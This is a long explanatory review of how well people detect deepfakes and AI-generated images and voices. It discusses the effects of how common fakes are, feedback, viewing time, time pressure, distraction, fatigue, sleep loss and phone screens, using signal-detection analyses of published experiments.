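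In the preprint of the political study, Groh and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that people don't expect a very high proportion of fakes, so those who saw 16 out of 20 may have held back from saying "fake" so often. If so, the group that saw many fakes behaved unusually, and the group that saw few might have behaved normally. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group saw equal numbers of real and fabricated speeches.

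Participants in the political experiment also had much less to learn from. They judged 20 speeches, compared with 100 clips at MIT, so the group shown few fakes saw only four of them. This could explain a weak adjustment but not one in the wrong direction.

The best-supported explanation is feedback. Over 100 clips in the MIT rare-fakes condition, someone who started with the baseline group's hit and false-alarm rates would miss about 5 fakes and wrongly flag about 22 real clips. About four out of five corrections would therefore be for calling a real clip fake.

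In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) suggest that people use feedback to balance their two kinds of error. The MIT participants came fairly close to this balance, with about 9 misses and 13 false alarms per 100 clips. The accuracy rule would have given them about 13 misses and 3 false alarms. Trying to balance errors would explain why they became reluctant to call clips fake, but less reluctant than the rule implies.

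Without feedback, people can only estimate how common fakes are from their own answers. Someone who keeps answering "real" may decide that fakes are rare, or may start to worry about missing them.

Lyu and colleagues tested people with and without feedback, using the same change in prevalence as at MIT, from 50% to 20%. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals whether pictures of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback after every answer, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" when blast cells were rare. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Among novices who started without feedback, it moved slightly the other way, from 0.04 to −0.09. Rarity did not lower d′ in either condition.

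The order of the tasks mattered too. Novices who did the part with feedback first stayed reluctant to identify cells as blast cells after the feedback stopped, even though blast cells had become common again. A deepfake experiment that trains people with feedback before the main test could bias its results in the same way.

Other tasks show similar patterns. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online experiment on skin lesions in which people who received feedback were reluctant to report targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, the effect disappeared or weakly reversed. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were readier to report a fracture when fractures were rare, like the participants in the political experiment, while experts were readier when fractures were common. *You shall not pass* tested a task closer to deepfake detection, spotting fake IDs, at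 three levels of feedback and three of prevalence. Its results also fit a criterion shift that feedback makes larger.

The broadest evidence comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a luggage scan. Rare targets made people more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.80 on a standardised scale where 0.8 usually counts as large. Rare targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Feedback after every trial was associated with a shift 0.97 larger.

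These numbers may be somewhat too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can be a sign that unimpressive results went unpublished, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible effects had usable data. Visual search also differs from judging a single clip. A gun in a suitcase is clearly a gun once someone finds it, but people have no agreed standard for how odd a face must look to count as fake.

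That difference may explain why the criterion reversed in the political experiment instead of shifting less. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants judged whether dots between blue and purple were blue. When blue dots became rare and participants got no feedback, they began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Viewers who see few obvious fakes may likewise start to count slightly odd clips as fake.

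People scrolling through a feed don't get feedback after each clip. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies that give such feedback may overestimate the effect of rarity in many everyday settings, and the warning applies to the MIT result. Rarity may still lead people to miss fakes in a feed. Lyu and colleagues point to studies in which people who already knew that targets were rare became reluctant to report them even without feedback. Someone who has watched thousands of genuine clips probably expects the next one to be genuine too.

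Feeds also contain a far smaller share of fakes than the MIT experiment did. In the meta-analysis, larger differences in prevalence went with larger shifts in the criterion, which suggests that the experiment understates the effect of rarity in feeds. However, the lack of feedback in feeds suggests that the experiment overstates this effect. Current evidence doesn't show which difference matters more.

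### A survey that resembled a feed

Cooke and colleagues tried to imitate several features of a feed at once. Their 1,276 participants scrolled down through images, sound recordings, silent videos and videos with sound, deciding whether each was authentic or synthetic. The clips lasted five or six seconds, and people could replay them. Participants saw reminders to keep to their usual browsing speed when they were a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. They received no feedback and didn't know what proportion of the items was synthetic.

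Overall, participants were right 51.2% of the time. Cooke and colleagues report accuracy of 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. People who described themselves as highly familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who had never heard of them.

Participants correctly identified 64.6% of authentic items but 38.8% of synthetic ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about 0.33. People could barely tell the two apart, and when in doubt they tended to answer "real". They may have brought this tendency with them from ordinary life. They can't have developed it by learning during the survey that fakes were rare, because about half of the items were synthetic and they received no feedback.

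The survey is weak evidence about viewing conditions because it had no comparison group that judged the same items slowly and carefully. Its results therefore don't separate the effect of scrolling from the effect of the fakes' quality.

The quality of the fakes is probably enough to explain the result for face images. The synthetic faces came from GANs, and participants scored 46.6%, close to the 49% scored by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' undergraduates, who weren't scrolling. Browsing may have had more effect on the videos, where participants scored 50.7%, far below the MIT baseline of 73%. But the two sets of videos came from different generators, and the MIT researchers had removed the most convincing fakes from theirs.

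The survey also differed from a feed. Participants had to use a computer, the researchers explained synthetic media to them at the start and, most importantly, fakes were as common as in a laboratory test. The result suggests that people who expect synthetic media still struggle to recognise it at browsing speed, including fakes that publicly available tools could already make before 2023.

### What would settle the question

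The MIT experiment remains the better guide to whether browsing conditions matter, because it changed them one at a time. However, its clips are face swaps from 2019, so its hit rates are a poor estimate of how many deepfakes people catch today. For current still images, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found that people struggled even in conditions that favoured careful inspection. But Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people classified both AI faces and AI voices significantly better than chance.

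The rarity of fakes can change people's answers even when they are already guessing. When d′ is close to zero, a viewer following the accuracy rule ignores how the clip looks and always gives the more common answer, so people who think fakes are rare would accept nearly all fakes as real.

Removing undetectable fakes beforehand probably made the losses at MIT look larger as well. If a third of the fakes in a feed were indistinguishable from real clips, viewers would flag those only as often as they flag real ones. The baseline hit rate would be about 58% instead of 73%, and cutting clips to two seconds would lower it by about 5 percentage points instead of 8.

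Testing conditions separately has the opposite effect, because someone scrolling may meet several at once. With 20% fakes and the baseline d′ of 1.29, a judge who follows the accuracy rule catches 33% of the fakes. If compression lowers d′ to 0.67, the best cutoff rises to 2.07 and the judge catches only 4%. Real viewers adjust their cutoff less than the rule requires, so they would probably catch more than that. Still, adding up the separate losses could badly underestimate the combined loss.

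Researchers would have to vary prevalence and feedback in the same deepfake experiment to settle the disagreement about rarity. They have paid little attention to feedback. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) notes that studies of audiovisual deepfakes mostly examine people's first judgments and overlook how they change after correction.

Such an experiment could randomly assign people to see 50%, 20% or 2% fakes, and give half of each group feedback after every clip and the other half none. The fakes for all groups should come from the same recent collection, with both strangers and public figures, so that familiarity can't be mistaken for an effect of rarity. If people become reluctant to call clips fake only when they receive feedback, the MIT result is mostly a product of the laboratory. If they become reluctant without it, the result probably applies to feeds too. Another group, told the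 true proportion at the start but given no feedback, would show whether knowing that fakes are rare is enough to make people reluctant.

The 2% groups would be the most informative and the most expensive. A participant who judges 100 clips would see only two fakes, far too few to measure one person's hit rate. Researchers would have to pool the answers of several hundred people, or run sessions so long that tiredness could also explain the misses.

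## Time pressure, distraction and fatigue

Someone who has been checking videos for an hour may miss a fake because they are tired, rushing to finish, half-listening to a colleague, or giving each clip less time than they did at the start. All of these can be mistaken for fatigue, but rest would fix only the tiredness.

Limited exposure means that the clip disappears, or the viewer scrolls on, before they have seen all they could, though they may then have unlimited time to decide. A response deadline limits the time to answer, even if the clip stays on the screen. A competing task takes up some of the viewer's attention while the clip plays. Fatigue results from time on task or lost sleep and carries over from one clip to the next.

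| Condition | What the viewer lacks | Expected effect on sensitivity (d′) | Expected effect on criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited exposure | Time to find a flaw | Falls, most of all for flaws that take searching | Rises if the viewer takes "no flaw seen" to mean "real" |
| Response deadline | Time to weigh the evidence | Falls once the deadline is shorter than the time people would take anyway | Moves towards whichever answer comes more readily |
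| Competing task | Attention | Falls if both tasks need the same sense or the same kind of attention | No clear prediction |
| Fatigue | Alertness | Falls if attention lapses | Rises if a viewer whose attention has lapsed answers "real" |

The predictions about the criterion are less certain than the others because they depend on what people answer when they have little evidence. People presumably answer "real" in ordinary life, where most footage is genuine, but could answer "fake" in an experiment where they are told at the start that there will be fakes.

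### A shorter look

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested how viewing time affects people's ability to spot AI-generated images. On a public website, 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers about whether images were real or AI-generated. The main phase, in the first half of 2024, used 149 real photographs and 450 images made with the diffusion models Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

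After a participant's first five images, the site randomly set the viewing time for each further image to one, five, ten or twenty seconds, or unlimited. Participants knew the limit beforehand and clicked a button to reveal the image.

| Viewing time | AI images correct | Real photographs correct | d′ | c | Share of AI images identified below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 1.17 | 0.00 | 43% |
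| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.48 | 0.00 | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | 1.58 | −0.05 | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | 1.65 | −0.09 | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | about 77% | 1.65 | −0.09 | 17% |

The d′ and c values are calculated from the two accuracy columns. Kamali and colleagues give exact figures for real photographs only at one and five seconds and note that accuracy then seems to level off, so the later rows use an assumed value of 77%.

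As expected, shorter viewing times lowered sensitivity, but they barely changed the criterion. More surprisingly, with only one second, people reached about 70% of the sensitivity they had with unlimited time.

In Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025), lead researcher Matthew Groh recommends looking for a few seconds longer as a simple step anyone can take. The results support this advice for people already looking for flaws, as every participant was. Looking longer may not help someone who does so because they like the picture.

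Results differed widely between images. For one fake, the share of people who recognised it rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty. People were slowest to find "functional implausibilities", such as a tennis racket with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on images with these flaws improved by 18% from one second to unlimited viewing, compared with 11% for images with distorted bodies and 11% for images with waxy skin or a film-like look.

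If developers of newer generators fix hands and faces first, viewers will have to search for the remaining flaws, and a short look will reduce their accuracy more than it did in 2024.

The researchers chose their 450 images for realism from more than 3,000. They also excluded from the analysis any image that people got right more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 fakes and 4 real photographs. People probably needed only a glance to recognise most of those 68 fakes, so a short viewing time would reduce accuracy less on an unsorted batch from the same tools.

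Most participants left early, and three quarters saw 16 images or fewer. This matters little for comparing time limits, because the site drew a new limit for each image, so the people who stayed contributed to all five conditions. The early departures could, however, distort a comparison between early and late answers.

People who see a photograph or video only briefly have less time to inspect it. With a video, as in the MIT experiment's two-second condition, they also miss any flaw that appears later.

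Recording how long people choose to take is a poor substitute for randomly assigning times. Liu (2026), in *Human Cognitive Processing Strategies in the Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Media*, timed 57 students on news articles, images and videos. The students were fastest and most accurate on videos, averaging 12 seconds and 74% accuracy. On news articles, they averaged 32 seconds and 72% accuracy.

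Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, found the reverse in a test of short news texts. People correctly judged whether the news was true 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, and 67.3% of the time when they answered faster. Both patterns could arise even if time itself made no difference, because people slow down for difficult items and careless people hurry through everything.

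### Answering against the clock

Deadlines are easiest to study in jobs that have them, such as passport control, where officers must decide quickly whether a traveller matches the passport photograph. Psychologists imitate this task by showing viewers pairs of photographs. Viewers answer "match" if both show the same person and "mismatch" if they don't.

Of the tasks that have been measured well, face matching is the most similar to deepfake detection. In both, the viewer inspects a face, usually a stranger's, for a subtle inconsistency, and in working life both mismatches and fakes are rare. Answering "mismatch" corresponds to answering "fake", so the criterion c rises as a viewer becomes more reluctant to say "mismatch".

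In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) gave students a time target for a whole block of face pairs, with no limit on any single pair, so students could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time later. A row of figures on the screen showed how many people were still in the queue, and a gauge showed whether the student was ahead of the target or behind it.

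Fysh and Bindemann (2017) used the same method with harder photographs in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*. Each pair combined a good portrait with a student ID picture taken at least three months earlier. In the first experiment, 80 students matched 200 pairs, with time targets ranging from ten seconds to two seconds per pair. Their d′ was lower at four and two seconds than at ten. In the second experiment, 60 students had targets ranging from eight seconds to two. Their d′ was lower at four seconds than at six, but the two-second target produced no statistically reliable loss.

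These losses were modest. Participants made about 7% more errors with the four-second target than with the ten-second target in the first experiment, and about 5% more than with the six-second target in the second. Accuracy fell mainly on mismatches, which matter most at a border. In the second experiment, students caught only 54% of them at targets of four and two seconds.

The time target at which accuracy dropped varied between experiments, so four seconds is not a fixed limit of human vision. Students given eight seconds took only about three on average, so a four-second target probably affected mainly their slower answers. With the easier photographs of the 2016 experiments, accuracy was about 85% at targets of both four and two seconds, and fell to about 75% only at one second. Six of the 20 students with the one-second target failed to meet it over the whole session. When the target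 changed from block to block, the target at which accuracy dropped varied between eight seconds and two.

Time pressure had no consistent effect on the criterion. Fysh and Bindemann found no reliable change in their first experiment, but in their second, students were more inclined to say "match" at four seconds than at six.

A moderator with a quota of clips works under a deadline, unlike someone scrolling through a feed, who doesn't have to give an answer. The face-matching results suggest that a tight quota would reduce the moderator's sensitivity somewhat. But watching a video takes longer than comparing two photographs, so we can't infer from those results what quota would be too tight.

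### A second task

People often hear the news while doing something else, and forgers already clone newsreaders' voices. In 2023 they used cloned voices of newsreaders from *Tagesschau*, a German news programme, to spread false claims about the war in Ukraine and the COVID-19 pandemic. A forger can lay a cloned voice over news footage in which the speaker never appears, so the forgery doesn't need a convincing face.

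Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) cite that case in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and test whether a light mental task makes such clones harder to detect. They used an open-source program to clone the voices of four newsreaders from NBC and the BBC, and had the clones speak the same sentences as the genuine recordings.

Thirty volunteers aged 20 to 36 judged 24 clips without a second task and another 24 while watching digits that changed every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. The researchers varied which condition came first. Average accuracy was 68% without the digit task and 66% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.6).

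The study was too small to establish that the digits did no harm. The reported spread of scores and the correlation of 0.32 between the two conditions imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 7.5 percentage points to a gain of about 3.5. The digit-counting task at MIT lowered viewers' scores by about 4 points, which is well within that range. Gohsen and colleagues would have needed nearly 90 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. Their result does make a much larger drop unlikely, such as one from 68% to 55%.

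The task was also easy. Only 11 of the 30 volunteers found it easier to judge the clips without the digits, while 13 noticed no difference and 6 found it easier with them. The volunteers saw the digits but heard the clips, whereas the MIT digits were overlaid on the face people were judging. The two results are compatible if distraction does the most harm when it uses the same sense as the clips.

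Although the average was unchanged, the digit task may have hurt some listeners and helped others. The standard deviation of the scores on cloned clips rose from 17 percentage points without the digits to 24 with them. But each listener heard only about a dozen clones per condition, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points.

In a second experiment, the same volunteers judged eight new clips, four of them with cloned voices, while watching matching news footage. The footage never showed the speaker, so it gave no visual clue that a voice was cloned. Accuracy rose to 75%, significantly higher than in either of the earlier conditions. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help people concentrate, as background music sometimes does.

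Practice could explain much of this improvement. The footage always came last, after each volunteer had judged 48 clips of the same four voices. Accuracy had already risen from 65% in each volunteer's first condition to 68% in the second, although that rise was not significant. Another 3-point rise from practice would account for nearly half of the further gain. The new clips may also have been easier, and there were only eight of them, so a single answer moved a volunteer's score by 12.5 points.

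The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that video doesn't severely impair people's ability to recognize a cloned voice, but only weak evidence that it helps. At least one volunteer found a clip more credible because of the video.

### Fatigue and drift

Fatigue should make people worse at telling fakes from real items. People who have settled into a routine may instead drift in their criterion, giving one answer more often. Either change can make them miss more fakes.

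A hypothetical viewer begins by catching 73% of fakes and wrongly flagging 28% of real clips. After an hour, the viewer's attention lapses on one clip in five, and the viewer always answers "real" for those clips. The table compares this viewer with one who stays fully attentive but whose criterion for calling a clip fake drifts to the same point.

| Viewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
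|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 73% | 28% | 1.20 | −0.02 |
| After an hour, with lapses | 58% | 22% | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| After an hour, with drift only | 63% | 19% | 1.20 | 0.27 |

The hit rates differ by only 5 percentage points. To separate lapses from drift in one person, a researcher would need that person's answers to several hundred fakes and as many real clips. In practice, studies therefore have to pool many people and report false alarms as well as hits.

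Loth and colleagues had participants rate short news texts on two scales, one for whether a human or a machine had written the text and one for whether the news was real or fake. Accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% over a person's first ten texts to 60.9% over texts 21 to 30, while accuracy about AI origin stayed near 56%. Loth and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric cognitive fatigue. They suggest that judging content may take more mental effort than judging origin, so accuracy on content may decline first.

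Few people can have reached the later texts. The 504 people in the study made 2,438 judgments, an average of fewer than five each. At most 96 of them could have judged 21 or more texts, even if everyone else stopped after one. If those who stayed were less accurate from the beginning, average accuracy would fall as the others left, even if no one got worse. Loth and colleagues didn't adjust for dropout, and they call the trend exploratory. When Kamali and colleagues looked at individual performance, they guarded against the same problem by following only the 15,205 people who saw at least ten images.

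The steady 56% also doesn't rule out a decline in people's judgment. The judgments that Loth and colleagues list for six language models add up to 2,355, so a machine had written almost every text. The figure is therefore close to a hit rate for machine-written text, which can stay level even if people become worse at recognising human writing. The fall in accuracy on fake news could likewise come from people calling more news real. The experiment used only text, so it can't show whether judging faces or voices tires people in the same way.

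Face matching offers better evidence because every student in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments judged all 200 pairs, so selective dropout can't explain the changes from the first block to the last. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the average rates, with "mismatch" as the positive answer.

| Experiment and block | Mismatches caught | Matches wrongly called mismatches | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
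| First experiment, first block | 74% | 34% | 1.06 | −0.12 |
| First experiment, last block | 53% | 19% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Second experiment, first block | 63% | 33% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Second experiment, last block | 54% | 24% | 0.81 | 0.30 |

As the session went on, the students accepted more impostors but wrongly rejected fewer genuine pairs. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. This drift towards "match" was separate from the effect of time pressure, since students worked through the time targets in different orders. It also did more harm than time pressure, accounting for up to 21% of errors on mismatches.

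Fewer than one pair in twelve was a mismatch, and the students knew that mismatches would be the minority. This may have contributed to the drift, but it can't be the whole cause, because Bindemann and colleagues found a similar drift when half of the pairs were mismatches.

Five-minute breaks didn't reverse the drift in *Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015), although rest ought to reverse it if tiredness is the cause. Twenty-five students judged 1,000 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches, with a break after every 200. They caught 73% of mismatches around the first break and 60% around the fourth, while their accuracy on matches stayed between 84% and 88%. They did no better just after a break than just before it, and no better overall than 25 students who had no enforced breaks. Moving another group to a different room every 200 pairs didn't stop the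 drift either.

The drift also began early, after the first 40 pairs, which makes tiredness a less likely cause. In several of the experiments, accuracy improved on matches while it fell on mismatches, and tired people should get worse at both. Bindemann and colleagues add that the drift disappears when people receive feedback on their answers. Feedback could plausibly show people that they are saying "match" too often, much as it seems to influence the criterion when targets are rare. It seems less likely to relieve exhaustion, although it might make a dull task more engaging.

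The students may still have tired during the 1,000-pair test. Their d′ fell from 1.89 around the first break to 1.58 around the fourth, which a drift in the criterion alone would not produce. They also sped up, from 3.5 seconds an answer to 2.2, so they may have been bored or keen to leave. Seeing the same 200 pairs five times might also have made mismatched faces seem to belong together. Alenezi and colleagues caution that their study, with 25 students in each group, could have missed a benefit from breaks.

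The cause of the drift towards "match" is unknown, so it is hard to say whether people judging deepfakes would drift towards "real". Students matching faces always have a second photograph to compare, while someone judging a video has only a general idea of how real footage looks. "Match" and "real" are both the unsuspicious answer, but people may drift towards them for different reasons.

Kamali and colleagues' results hint that they might. Their participants called 63% of images fake at the start, and this tendency weakened after a few images. However, the website didn't balance real and AI images for the first few months. If it had shown them in proportion to the whole collection, about three quarters would have been AI-generated, and people of average accuracy would have answered "fake" about 64% of the time even with hardly any bias.

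Nearly all of these experiments used students, which seems a smaller problem. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that passport officers were no more accurate than students. When the officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. Job experience therefore doesn't ensure accuracy in face matching, and it may not ensure accuracy among professionals who check videos.

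The drift is more relevant to those professionals than to people scrolling through a feed, who rarely give explicit verdicts. If moderators miss more fakes late in a session because they are tired, they need shorter sessions. If their criterion has drifted, breaks may achieve little, and employers might do better to slip known fakes into the queue and tell moderators which ones they missed.

### Lost sleep and long shifts

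Nobody appears to have tested how lost sleep, late hours or long shifts affect deepfake detection. A search of PubMed, an index of medical research, finds no such study, but PubMed leaves out much of the computing literature, where one might appear.

Beattie, Walsh and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual impairment in face identification with poor sleep*, gave 102 visitors at a science centre a standard face-matching test of 40 pairs. The 25 whose questionnaire answers indicated insomnia were somewhat less accurate than the rest, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

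A second experiment used sleep diaries to compare 25 people who had slept no more than 6.5 hours on each of the previous three nights with 25 who had slept at least 7. The short sleepers averaged 5.2 hours a night and the others 8. The short sleepers made more errors, and the difference was fairly large (Cohen's d = 0.74).

Among the poor sleepers, those with insomnia mainly accepted too many mismatches, while the short sleepers mainly rejected too many matches. A loss of sensitivity fits these results better than a general push towards one answer, which should have made both groups err in the same direction.

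The results don't prove that poor sleep caused the errors. People with insomnia are also more likely to be anxious or depressed, which might impair face matching, and Beattie and colleagues call for experiments that restrict people's sleep. *Sleep deprivation impairs the accurate recognition of human emotions* (2010) reports an experiment in which 37 healthy young adults were randomly assigned to go without sleep or to rest normally. Sleep loss made them worse at reading emotions in faces. That skill also depends on small facial details, but the experiment didn't test whether people could detect forgeries.

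*The Impact of Sleep on Face Recognition Memory* reviews other sleep research, which concerns memory for faces. This research is less relevant to deepfakes of strangers, because viewers have no earlier memory of the face to compare with what they see.

These studies also don't cover long shifts. The students who judged 1,000 pairs spent only about an hour on the task, and the study didn't deprive them of sleep. A night-shift moderator might be short of sleep and also make repetitive judgments for hours. Estimating the combined effect by adding separate results from rested students and sleepy volunteers would be guesswork.

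Poor sleepers also seemed unaware that they were doing worse. In both of Beattie and colleagues' experiments, they were about as confident as everyone else in their correct answers, and those with insomnia were more confident than good sleepers in their wrong ones. If the same is true of deepfakes, asking tired moderators how sure they feel would be a poor way to choose which of their decisions to recheck.

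## Phones and small screens

People who are tired or busy often watch videos on a phone, which could make fakes harder to detect in three ways. The small picture may hide detail. The platform may send a smaller or more heavily compressed file to a phone than to a computer. People may also use phones more hastily and in noisier places. Zooming in can reveal detail hidden by the small picture, but it can't restore detail missing from the file. People in a hurry will still watch hastily even with a larger picture or a better file.

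Several studies have found that people are worse at spotting synthetic media on phones. Much of the difference could come from who uses phones and where they use them.

### What a small picture hides

How large a picture looks depends on its width, w, and its distance from the eye, d. The angle it spans is

angle = 2 × arctan(w / 2d)

A video 1,280 pixels wide spans about 13° of the viewer's visual field when it is shown 7 cm wide on a phone held 30 cm away, with about 96 pixels per degree. The same video spans about 28° when it is shown 30 cm wide on a monitor 60 cm away, with about 46 pixels per degree.

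On an eye chart, normal (20/20) vision means being able to make out details one sixtieth of a degree across, or 60 pixels per degree. By that standard, someone at the monitor can see every pixel, but someone holding the phone can't make out details smaller than about 1.6 pixels.

| How the viewer watches the 1,280-pixel video | Pixels per degree | Smallest visible detail with 20/20 vision |
|---|---|---|
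| Phone upright, at 30 cm | 96 | 1.6 pixels |
| Phone upright, at 20 cm | 64 | 1.1 pixels |
| Phone sideways, at 30 cm (video 12.4 cm wide) | 55 | Every pixel |
| Phone upright, at 30 cm, zoomed in twofold | 48 | Every pixel, in half the width |
| Monitor, at 60 cm | 46 | Every pixel |

Turning a phone sideways lets viewers see nearly all the detail they miss when it's upright. Holding it closer works too, but many people past middle age can't focus at 20 cm without reading glasses. If the screen is fewer than 1,280 pixels across, the phone also shrinks the video to fit, and zooming in restores the lost detail.

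Many people see better than the eye-chart standard. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) moved a display towards and away from 18 observers to find the resolution beyond which the observers could see no improvement. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, and some observers reached 120. The average observer in that group would see almost all the detail even on the upright phone.

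However, that limit applies to strong contrasts. Faint details must be larger to be visible, and many artifacts are faint, such as a slight change of skin tone along the edge of a swapped face. Ashraf and colleagues also found that the limit depends on colour, at 89 for red-green patterns but only 53 for yellow-violet ones.

Most of the flaws people cite when explaining why something looked fake are much larger than a pixel or two. A finger 20 pixels wide spans about a fifth of a degree on the upright phone, 12 times the smallest detail that normal vision resolves. An extra finger, a tennis racket with slack strings or lips that stay open on a "b" should remain visible. So should jerky head movements and speech out of sync with the mouth. The upright phone is more likely to hide fine grain, shimmer along single strands of hair and a seam one pixel wide. Waxy skin falls in between, because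 viewers can recognise it partly from missing pores and partly from the overall sheen.

Many clips also have so few pixels that a viewer with normal sight can see all of them on a phone. A vertical video 720 pixels wide has about 54 pixels per degree on the upright phone, and the 360-pixel clips from the MIT experiment would have about 27. If a platform sends the phone a 640-pixel version of the wider video, the viewer can see every pixel that arrives, but half of the original pixels across the width are gone. Holding the phone closer enlarges the image without recovering the lost detail.

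The calculation shows what a person could make out by looking straight at the right spot, but a visible flaw may still be easier to overlook when it is small. The calculation can therefore rule out lost resolution as the cause of a difference between devices, but not other effects of size.

### The gap between phone and computer users

In the largest of the comparisons, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits between August 2025 and January 2026. Half were photographs, and ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 generated the other half as copies of photographs. Participants had no time limit and received no feedback after the practice round. The 334 who used a computer scored 3.65 percentage points higher than the 1,330 who used a phone (95% confidence interval roughly 2.4 to 4.9 points).

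The reported averages imply that phone users caught about 84% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged about 15% of the photographs, while computer users caught about 87% and wrongly flagged 11%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.0 on phones and 2.4 on computers, with a criterion close to zero on both. Phone users were therefore slightly worse at telling AI portraits from photographs, not just more inclined to accept images as real.

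Lost resolution is an unlikely reason. The portraits were 512 pixels wide, so at 7 cm across and 30 cm away they had about 38 pixels per degree, a level of detail that people with normal vision can easily see. Phone users who said they had looked at texture scored 4 points higher than those who didn't, after adjustment for age, sex and the other cues they reported. This suggests that surface detail was still useful on a small screen, though the exact difference is uncertain because a fault in the form ticked nearly every cue for 202 people.

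Age could explain much more of the gap. Accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age among phone users and by 0.23 among computer users, though few of the computer users were over 40. To produce the whole 3.65-point gap, the two groups' average ages would have to differ by about six years at the phone users' rate of decline, or about sixteen at the computer users' rate.

The steeper decline on phones is harder to explain by a difference in average age. Phones may have made the task harder for older people because they had trouble focusing on the screen at reading distance. The few older people who took an online AI quiz on a computer may also have been unusually comfortable with technology. Participants chose their own device, and Kim and Kim didn't measure eyesight, viewing distance or distraction, so their data can't separate these explanations.

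A student project at Bowdoin College (2026) found a somewhat larger gap. Students on a data science course asked fellow students, faculty and staff to judge ten images each from a set of 40 photographs and 40 AI images. Among the 419 people they analysed, those on laptops got 7.16 images right on average and those on phones 6.63. The p-value of 0.0008 implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 images.

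The students didn't assign devices at random. They encouraged first-years and juniors to use phones and sophomores and seniors to use laptops, gave faculty and staff mixed instructions, and let each participant make the final choice. Device choice was therefore related to class year and age. In the best-fitting model of the full sample, which included age, gender and race, device no longer had a statistically significant effect, while being over 25 was associated with lower scores.

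The loss of significance doesn't show that the device made no difference, since the estimate may have shrunk or only become less certain. In a separate model of the 335 students, phone use was still associated with lower scores (p = 0.007). Age is unlikely to explain that result, because most undergraduates are close in age. Class year might, because the model didn't include it and the groups encouraged to use laptops were on average more than a year further through college.

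Comparing people within the same class year would avoid this problem. The students did this for first-years and juniors and found no significant difference in either group. But with 93 first-years and 54 juniors, they had well under a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half an image in either group. The Bowdoin College project page says that the survey doesn't establish causation and calls for a randomised trial.

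The study that researchers cite as evidence that the viewing device affects deepfake video detection is *Individual Deep Fake Recognition Skills are Affected by Viewer’s Political Orientation* (2023). Sütterlin, Ask and colleagues showed 163 adults clips of politicians, half of which the team had faked with lip-sync software. People using phones and tablets recognised considerably fewer of the fakes than those using stationary computers.

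This study mainly concerned politics, and its abstract doesn't mention randomly assigning participants to devices. More conservative participants recognised fewer fakes, especially when they agreed with what the politician said. If they were also more likely to use a phone, their politics would explain some of the difference attributed to the device. The abstract also gives no false-alarm rates, so phone users may only have been more inclined to answer "real".

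The phone group may have been tiny. The Bowdoin College students report average ranks of 63.90 for phones and tablets and 82.94 for computers. The average rank among 163 people is 82, so if the comparison divided all 163 participants into these two groups, only about eight used a phone or tablet. The phone group could have been larger if the comparison left some people out.

### When people can't choose their device

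Randomly assigning people to phones or computers makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Figl and Remus (2023), in *Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow*, show how much difference random assignment can make. They gave university students puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, when the ark was Noah's. They compared the devices in three ways, with different students each time.

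| How students came to use a device | Students | Correct on a computer | Correct on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| They chose it | 342 | 60.4% | 52.7% |
| Random assignment | 171 | 59.4% | 59.0% |
| Each student used both | 310 | 59.5% | 59.2% |

Among students who chose their device, the gap was nearly 8 points, larger than in either survey of AI images. It almost disappeared in the other two experiments. The students who chose phones described themselves as more intuitive and less reflective. Once Figl and Remus accounted for these self-descriptions and gender, the device no longer made a significant difference, even among students who chose their own.

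The randomised experiment was too small to settle the matter alone, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in favour of computers to 6 in favour of phones. The experiment in which each student used both devices was much more precise, and its results make it unlikely that the loss on phones is more than about 3 points.

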